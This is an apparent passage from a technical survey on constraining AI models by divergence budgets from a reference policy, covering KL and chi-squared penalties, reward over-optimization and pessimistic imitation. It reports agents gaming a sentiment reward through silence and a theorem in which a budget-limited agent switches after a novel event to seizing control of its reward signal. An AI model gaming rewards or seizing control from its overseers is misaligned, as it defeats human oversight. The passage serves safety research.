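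For a developer limiting an agent, the series of prompts is the more serious problem, because an agent may call its model thousands of times in one task. 300 nats per call is about 430 bits. A KL budget for the whole task would have to be split among all the calls, leaving very little for each.

### Protecting the whole interaction

Aloni Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. His definition compares the real world, where a person uses a model trained on the full dataset, with a clean room, where the same person behaves the same way but uses a model trained without one copyrighted work or anything derived from it.

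A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in the real world. The definition covers the user's final output after any number of prompts and allows for what the user already knew. It protects someone who asks innocent questions and unknowingly receives a copied paragraph, but not someone who pastes in a novel and asks for a copy, because that user would copy in the clean room too.

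Differentially private training satisfies this definition if no copyrighted work has contributed to more than one item in the dataset. The real risk is then roughly

κ ≈ e^ε × N × β,

where ε is the privacy parameter and N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the real risk below one in ten requires a clean-room risk of about three in a billion. Aloni Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check this, including the user.

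The condition on the data is also hard to meet. He thinks building a suitable dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. That leaves narrower uses such as fine-tuning an existing model. This protection comes from how the strong model is trained, so a developer can't add it to a finished model by running a small anchor beside it.

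## Penalizing divergence from the starting model during reinforcement learning

Anchored Decoding enforces its budget at every token. Reinforcement learning applies a softer limit earlier, while the strong model is still in training. During training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the scores come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, and some answers score well even though people would dislike them. The usual protection is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

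The reference is usually a checkpoint of the same model, saved before reinforcement learning began. It has the same size and pretraining, so only the later training makes it weaker. The capability gap therefore starts small, and the penalty doesn't push the strong model towards clumsy writing the way an anchor like TinyComma would. But the developer can't assume this reference is too small to scheme, so any trust in it has to be based on how they trained and tested it.

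### The objective and its solution

Write A(y) for the reference's probability of answer y, S(y) for the trained policy's, and r(y) for the proxy reward. Training tries to maximize

average of r(y) under S − β × KL(S ‖ A).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The best possible policy is

S*(y) = A(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln(S*(y)/A(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

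β ln Z − β × KL(S ‖ S*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when S equals S*.

An answer that is impossible under the reference stays impossible, whatever its reward. For other answers, the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if all rewards lie within a range of width R, the ratio can reach about exp(R/β). The penalty therefore caps the ratio when rewards are bounded, but the cap rises very quickly as β falls. With R = 1, it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

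### How large a reward error has to be

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The good one has a true reward of 1 and the bad one a true reward of 0. The reference gives the bad answer a probability of one in a million. The reward model scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad one by an amount e, so the bad answer's proxy reward is e. Under the best policy,

odds of the bad answer = odds under the reference × exp((e − 1)/β).

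With β = 0.1, a reward error of 1.5 raises the bad answer's probability to 0.015%, an error of 2 raises it to 2.2%, 2.38 to 50%, and 3 to 99.8%. The bad answer becomes as likely as the good one when the error reaches 1 + β ln(1/q), where q is the bad answer's probability under the reference model. This formula is nearly exact when q is small.

| Coefficient β | Error needed if the bad answer is one in a million | Error needed if it is one in a trillion |
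|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 28.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 3.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| 0.001 | 1.014 | 1.028 |

When the penalty coefficient β is small, the reference model provides little protection against the bad answer. At β = 0.01, almost all of the protection comes from the reward model ranking the two answers correctly. Making the bad answer a million times rarer under the reference model adds only 0.14 to the reward error needed for the trained model to favor it.

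A penalty can also be too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that, in simulated robot control, a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations became overconfident in situations the experts had never visited. In those situations, the penalty pulled the policy being trained towards poor actions.

### Over-optimization in the 2022 experiments

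*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy is optimized further against a flawed reward model. The experiments used GPT-3 models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and then optimized a policy against each proxy.

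The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This decline is called *over-optimization*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

- For best-of-N sampling, gold reward = d(a − b × d).
- For reinforcement learning, gold reward = d(a − b × ln d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures the early gain and b the later loss, and b shrank steadily as the proxies got larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). According to these formulas, best-of-N loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Beyond these points, the policy is worse than the one it started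 from.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, with an effect similar to stopping an unpenalized run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, so the researchers set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, penalizing divergence from the starting model doesn't direct training towards better answers, and a developer could get the same benefit by monitoring the divergence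 and stopping in time.

A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. This is mildly reassuring about the capability gap, but the comparison covered only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and expected that their curves might not hold for models that could.

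### How much divergence the preference data can support

The right amount of divergence depends on how much the reward model has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows K nats, they prove that

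gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past K = ln(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise the limit, and it increases the risk of over-optimization. With 300,000 comparisons and the most generous value, p = 1, that point comes at 13.3 nats. A thousand times more data would move it only to about 20.2.

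The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The predicted growth with the square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation.

A budget chosen to get the most from the reward model isn't necessarily safe. By the inequality for KL budgets, 13.3 nats would allow a one-in-a-million event under the reference model to happen about 97% of the time.

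### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The size of typical reward errors matters less than how common extreme ones are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

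The proof picks a high score t and raises the chance of scoring above it to c/t, keeping everything else in proportion. Since those scores all exceed t, this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / original chance of scoring above t).

The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the original chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

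| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | KL cost with the heavy tail | KL cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10 million | One in a million | 0.000034 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference except one time in a million, when it produces something with an enormous score. With the light tail, raising the average score by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

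The theorem is not directly about the true reward, but Kwa and colleagues also show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy then has a huge proxy reward but is no more useful than the reference. These results hold even if the reward error is not independent of the true reward, though they assume that the reward depends only on the finished text, as is natural for a chatbot. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the solution formula also breaks down, because Z is infinite for every β.

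Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if the true reward and the error are both normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any increase in the score comes from the true reward, because a high score is most likely to combine a fairly good answer with a fairly large error. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an extreme error.

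Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but varies only among mediocre answers. Selecting for high scores then yields mediocre answers with large errors, so the true reward returns to its average.

Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores of ordinary text from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. However, one test on random tokens was ambiguous, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Since Gao and colleagues still saw over-optimization, Kwa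 and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because the features that push a score too high may also make the answer worse.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this may erase important differences between outcomes. For example, a stock-trading system could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties

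An answer that becomes a million times as likely adds only 13.8 nats times its new probability to the KL divergence. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the likelihood ratio, not its logarithm, and subtracts 1. In the earlier example with three answers, it is 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 ≈ 1.03.

A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts rare events far more than a limit on KL divergence does. If an event has probability q under the reference model and the chi-squared divergence is at most C, its probability under the strong model is at most q + √(C × q). With C = 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.1%, and that of a one-in-a-trillion event to about one in a million. A KL limit of 1 nat would let the same two probabilities rise to 9.5% and 4.3%.

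Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the solution formula to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. With both penalties, the best policy's likelihood ratio is at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. In the example with two answers and β = 0.1, the error of 2.38 that raised the bad answer to 50% would raise it to only about 12 in a million. An equally rare correct solution with the same reward advantage would also reach only about 12 in a million, which is the usual drawback of capping the ratio.

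The method, called χPO, was tested on summarizing forum posts with a model of about one billion parameters. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| Coefficient β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally at the standard setting (first row). χPO does better when the developer trains for too long or sets the coefficient too low, partly because its penalty is stronger at the same coefficient.

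Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that covers the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the reference's own behavior. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared divergence)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the policy is sure to improve on the reference if its proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The developer uses a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure, which also makes ρ hard to know.

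Their divergence also compares how often the two policies reach each situation and act in a given way there, whereas the penalty in RLHF compares only the probabilities of actions in the situations the trained policy reaches. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but when an agent takes many steps, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

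The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Policy | Diabetes treatment (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

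In the diabetes simulation, whether the penalty compared situations mattered much more than which divergence it used, since a KL penalty on situations and actions scored −48.9. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by less than the KL runs varied, and both did far better than no penalty.

### Pessimistic reward models

If the problem comes from overrated answers, a developer can try to correct the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by fine-tuning. A base policy writes up to 128 answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy. It also keeps the reward model's predictions consistent with people's recorded preferences, so an answer keeps a high score only if the preference data supports it.

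The experiments used the same kind of summarization task and the same model size as Huang and colleagues, and a larger language model compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
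| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward model, removing the penalty improved the summaries. They were only 0.6 percentage points better than those from ordinary RLHF with a penalty, so the experiment mainly shows that a policy can move very far from its reference and still write decent summaries. At a divergence of 114 nats, the reference no longer limits the probability of any event that a developer could plausibly worry about. Safety then depends on the reward model and the preference data. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee about quality, but it assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and it compares the result only with policies that the data covers. They tested only small models and fixed datasets.

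### The penalty in recent reasoning training

Much recent reinforcement learning trains models to solve problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward is often 1 or 0. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss, whereas RLHF traditionally subtracts it from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers also use the penalty when training reasoning models on checkable answers.

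Published training reports differ on how much of it to keep:

- **Kept, but weak.** *Through the Valley* (2025) used a coefficient of 0.0001. *Euston* (2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements, used 0.001. The report says that this leaves the model a lot of freedom to move, and treats a separate test of its general abilities as essential for that reason.
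- **Reset.** *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced the reference with the latest policy at intervals. Training can run for thousands of steps, after which the policy may be far from where it began, and the resets were meant to balance exploration against stability.
- **Adjusted by subject.** *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the strength between domains and found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. It also corrected the usual estimate of KL divergence, which was biased because the sampled answers came from a slightly older policy.
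- **Dropped.** *DeepTool* (2026), a smaller project on models that use tools, set the coefficient to 0 and relied on clipping to keep updates small.

These are open models and small experiments, so they don't establish what the leading closed laboratories do.

The case for a weak penalty is strongest when the checker is reliable. *Euston* points out that text that would flatter a judge has no effect on a program that compares final answers, so there is less reward error to guard against. The penalty also works against the purpose of the training, which is to make rare correct solutions common. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward would find a solution only 2.2% of the time if the starting model finds it once in a million attempts. But a checker that compares only final answers gives full reward for a correct one even if the model reached it by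 a method the developer would reject.

At these coefficients, the penalty alone barely limits how far the model diverges from the starting model. For rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.001 caps the probability ratio between the two models at e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. This figure isn't exact because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but ordinary rescaling wouldn't make the cap useful. In practice, the divergence depends on the number and size of the training steps.

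### What a moving reference does to a bound

Resetting the reference removes the penalty for all the divergence accumulated so far. Suppose a developer enforced a strict KL budget of 1 nat between resets, which a penalty doesn't do. The table tracks the probability of a bad event under this budget, starting at one in a million.

| Stage | Probability under the current reference | Highest probability at the end of the stage |
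|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 68% | 100% |

A single budget of 3 nats from the original reference would have allowed the event a probability of about 26%. With two resets, the final policy can be 13.8 nats from the original, because KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. Ratio caps limit the cumulative change better. Three stages, each with a cap of e, give a combined cap of about 20, which keeps the event's probability below 21 in a million, but ten such stages would allow 2.2%.

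Moving the reference can still improve the model. Gao and colleagues considered what happens when developers collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model at each stage. If the constants in their curve stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k stages increases the gold reward by b × d × ln k. That gain comes from correcting the reward model, so there is no reason to expect it from a reset without new feedback.

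A developer who resets the reference can still measure how far the model has moved by keeping a copy of the original checkpoint and calculating the final policy's divergence from it. This measurement is an average over the prompts the developer tries, and it comes after training has finished.

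## A teaching agent regularized to an imitation of people

The reference policy in a KL penalty is often derived from a network trained to predict text written by people. A developer may trust that network because they trust the people, at least to avoid the worst outcomes. But the penalty measures how far the strong model has moved from the network, not from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues proved that when the reference is an idealized predictor, a modest KL budget can allow a policy that earns almost the maximum reward, even if the trusted people would never behave that way. They also trained a small agent that exploited a real predictor in a similar but harmless way.

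### The gap between people and their imitator

Suppose some trusted people always place a coin tails up. An imitator that starts with a uniform prior over the rate of heads and is trained on 998 tails in a row gives heads a probability of one in 1,000, which is a sensible estimate from the evidence. Training a predictor reduces the KL divergence from the people to the imitator, which here is only 0.001 nats.

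If the strong model copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes places the coin heads up and they never do. Cohen and colleagues use a coin like this to prove that the people and the strong model can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the strong model is infinitely far from the people. With a budget of 1 nat, the strong model could choose heads 22% of the time.

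More data would help here. After about a million tails, the imitator gives heads a one-in-a-million chance, and the same budget lets the agent raise that probability to 9.5%. The main theorem concerns a harder case, in which the imitator must predict what people would do in a situation that has never come up.

### A reward-maximizing policy that fits the budget

The idealized predictor in the theorem is a *Bayesian mixture*, which averages the predictions of many candidate models. Each candidate ν starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the mixture multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its probability for the next action is

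ξ(action | history) = sum over candidates of weight(ν | history) × ν(action | history).

*Solomonoff induction* is the mixture of all the computer programs that can make such predictions. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. The *description length* K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, or that recognizes it if it is an event.

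Let U be the reward function, let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any expected reward below the best attainable. The theorem states that some policy S earns more than v from then on while satisfying

KL(S ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d.

This form comes from the proof, and the published statement has a looser constant. A function that adds up rewards has a very short description, and so do many events. The third term is a number that a search program uses to check whether a policy is good enough, and v can be adjusted to make that number simple. The constant d covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Δ doesn't depend on whether the people would ever act like S.

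The proof adds a twin to the mixture for every candidate:

1. Take any candidate program and write a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs. After E, the twin predicts that the people will start maximizing U.
2. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Before E, the original and the twin make identical predictions, so no amount of evidence can change the ratio of their weights.
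4. Every candidate has a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. After E, all the twins predict the same reward-maximizing actions. For every sequence y of later actions, ξ(y) is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) × S(y).

The log likelihood ratio of S to the mixture never exceeds Δ bits, so neither does its average. If Δ were 30 bits (about 21 nats), the mixture would assign a probability of about one in a billion to the people turning into reward maximizers after E, which is a reasonable level of doubt about a situation nobody has seen. The strong model can then make that behavior certain with a KL divergence from the mixture of only about 21 nats.

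Step 5 limits every ratio, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ would allow the same policy. The weakness comes from the probabilities the anchor assigns, and measuring distance from the same anchor differently doesn't remove it.

Even if it starts in a familiar situation, the strong model can imitate the reference without using any of its budget, then switch to different behavior after the first simple event without precedent. Whether the switch is dangerous depends on a further assumption, which Cohen and colleagues make, that the agent can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by seizing control of its reward signal and stopping people from interfering. The theorem shows that a policy of this kind would fit the budget, but not that a particular training method would find one or that no harmless policy could score as well.

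### Why more data helps so slowly

Collecting more data on human behavior affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. The more recent event takes longer to describe, but not by much.

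They prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof relies on the fact that reaching step T is an event that first happens at step T, and some enormous values of T, such as ten to the power of a googol, have very short descriptions.

Those round numbers may lie far beyond an agent's working life, so the proposition makes the opportunities look closer than they are. But nearby events also have short descriptions. A standard code writes the number t in roughly log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, so going from a million steps of data to a trillion adds only about 22 bits, or 15 nats, to the description that singles out the next step. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having huge datasets.

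### The silent teacher

The 2024 experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, which was close to the state of the art for such models at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the reference policy. After each reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT rated how positive the student's words were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

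Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty on divergence at each token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never began to learn. They switched to a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode and lets the agent decide how much of what remains to use on each token. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

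The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, and a silent exchange uses very few tokens. If an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for 5 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 5 points in total, or 32 silent ones, worth 16.

Most of the KL divergence came early. The first few empty lines are unlikely under Mixtral, but once a transcript contains several, Mixtral predicts more. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges and again added almost no divergence after the first change. The 10-nat limit was too tight for agents to change the spacing or make every line empty, but they still used nearly all of it to push the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

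GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps meeting remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but were more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data. This is a judgment about plausibility, because nobody can calculate how likely the people behind a training set were to produce a given conversation.

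The experiment supports the part of the theory in which an optimizer pushes a predictor into a simple pattern and then continues that pattern with little regularization penalty. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence has a short description whatever the reward is. The agent also couldn't seize control of its reward, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the most dangerous case.

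### Total divergence and divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token without reducing the share of empty lines, which stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The agent uses most of its budget to establish the pattern, so a longer episode gives it more time to benefit.

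The average per token can therefore mislead. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average about 0.04 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to focus on the total. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, an average of 0.04 nats adds up to 4,000 nats. Under the theorem, that would be enough for a switch in behavior that takes about 5,800 bits, or 720 bytes of code, to specify.

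### How far the theorem applies to real predictors

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues answer that it is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. That is only loose support, because a network can prefer simple explanations without giving meaningful probability to the hypothesis that people will become reward maximizers after some new event.

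Much depends on whether the strong model incurs a penalty for unusual behavior once or at every step. Suppose it takes 100 unusual actions, and the reference initially gives each a probability of one in 1,000. If the reference never adapts, the total penalty is 691 nats. If it adapts after three actions and predicts the rest, the total is about 21 nats. A Bayesian mixture adapts because its weight shifts to the candidates that predicted the behavior. The silent teacher is good evidence that real language models do the same for simple patterns.

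The theorem's mixture includes programs that search for the best actions with no limit on computation, so it can predict every step of even an ingenious plan. A real anchor can't predict steps that it could never have worked out, and each of those steps uses up more of the budget. A wide capability gap should therefore make the budget more effective against ingenious plans than the theorem suggests, although ingenious *useful* work uses up just as much of it. A harmful plan could also consist mostly of ordinary steps, such as sending emails and running commands, that the anchor predicts easily. And a developer who improves the anchor so that useful work uses less of the budget also brings it closer to the theorem's mixture.

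In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the experiment to adversarial examples, where tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. The reader suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, so that both individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. A summary of the silent lessons would look odd, but the suggestion has not been tested.

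### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues instead recommend the *pessimistic* imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also keeps weights on many candidate models of the people, but it doesn't average them. It ranks the candidates from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

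Suppose two candidates are plausible and have equal weight.

| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If candidate 2 is correct, the people never take action C. The pessimistic imitator gives C a probability of zero, whereas the ordinary average gives it 5%, which a strong model could amplify.

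Cohen and colleagues prove in one line that a limit based on this imitator carries over to the people. Write H(y) for the people's true probability of an action or sequence of actions y, A(y) for the pessimistic imitator's and S(y) for the strong model's. If the true model of the people is among the plausible candidates, A(y) can't be larger than H(y), because it is built from minimums over a set that includes the true model. So S(y)/A(y) is at least S(y)/H(y) for every y. Averaging the logarithms over the strong model's outputs gives

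KL(S ‖ H) ≤ KL(S ‖ A).

A strong model within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the people. A ratio cap carries over in the same way.

The true model usually stays in the plausible set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains why by treating 1 divided by the true model's weight as a stock price. This price never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. Otherwise, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if the price reached that level. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w. The combined weight used for comparison is at most 1, so if α is below δ × w, the true model always stays in the set with at least that probability.

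### The price of pessimism

The developer has to choose α without knowing w, the prior weight of the correct model. If α is too large, the set may exclude the correct model. If α is too small, many bad candidates stay in the set and the imitator asks for help constantly. The proof also assumes that one candidate matches the people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings and hope that a close match would be enough.

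They prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so θ has to shrink, but the bound allows this to take a very long time. If there are two actions, w is 1% and α is 0.1%, the true model drops out with probability at most 10%, and the sum can be as large as 4.8 trillion. The imitator could therefore ask at each of the first 4.8 trillion steps without violating the bound.

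A toy example by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda went much better. The imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the pattern of recommendations was clearly wrong. It had about half a million candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it averaged 487 requests for help, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. This shows that the query bound can be very loose. It doesn't show that the method works with real people, because the behavior being imitated followed one of the candidate models exactly.

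When the strong model trains against a pessimistic imitator, disagreement among the candidates uses up the strong model's budget. In the table's example, the imitator's probabilities for A, B and C add up to 0.8, so a strong model that always acts is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, from the imitator. A hundred such decisions would use at least 22 nats of the budget, even if the strong model behaved exactly as the people would. If the candidates have no action in common, every policy that always acts is infinitely far from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the strong model decline to act, ideally with a person on hand to take over.

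Letting people take over also carries some risk. If the imitator asks with probability θ, it and the people together can take an action up to 1 + θ times as often as the people would alone, and these factors multiply over a long task. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that becomes ever rarer when people act alone also becomes rarer when the imitator and people act together, but their guarantee tightens extremely slowly.

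Pessimism also limits what the strong model can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an earlier pessimistic agent, has only informal arguments that more pessimistic versions of the agent would still modestly exceed a human mentor. In the forum discussion, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another point was that people can judge results they couldn't produce. Someone could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if many of the steps would never have occurred to a person, but a limit based on human behavior would discourage those steps.

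### Work towards usable versions

Pessimistic imitation was still a theoretical proposal when Cohen and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in 2025. It requires far too much computation to use with a language model. Related work has tested or approximated parts of the idea, but not as a reference policy for training a language model.

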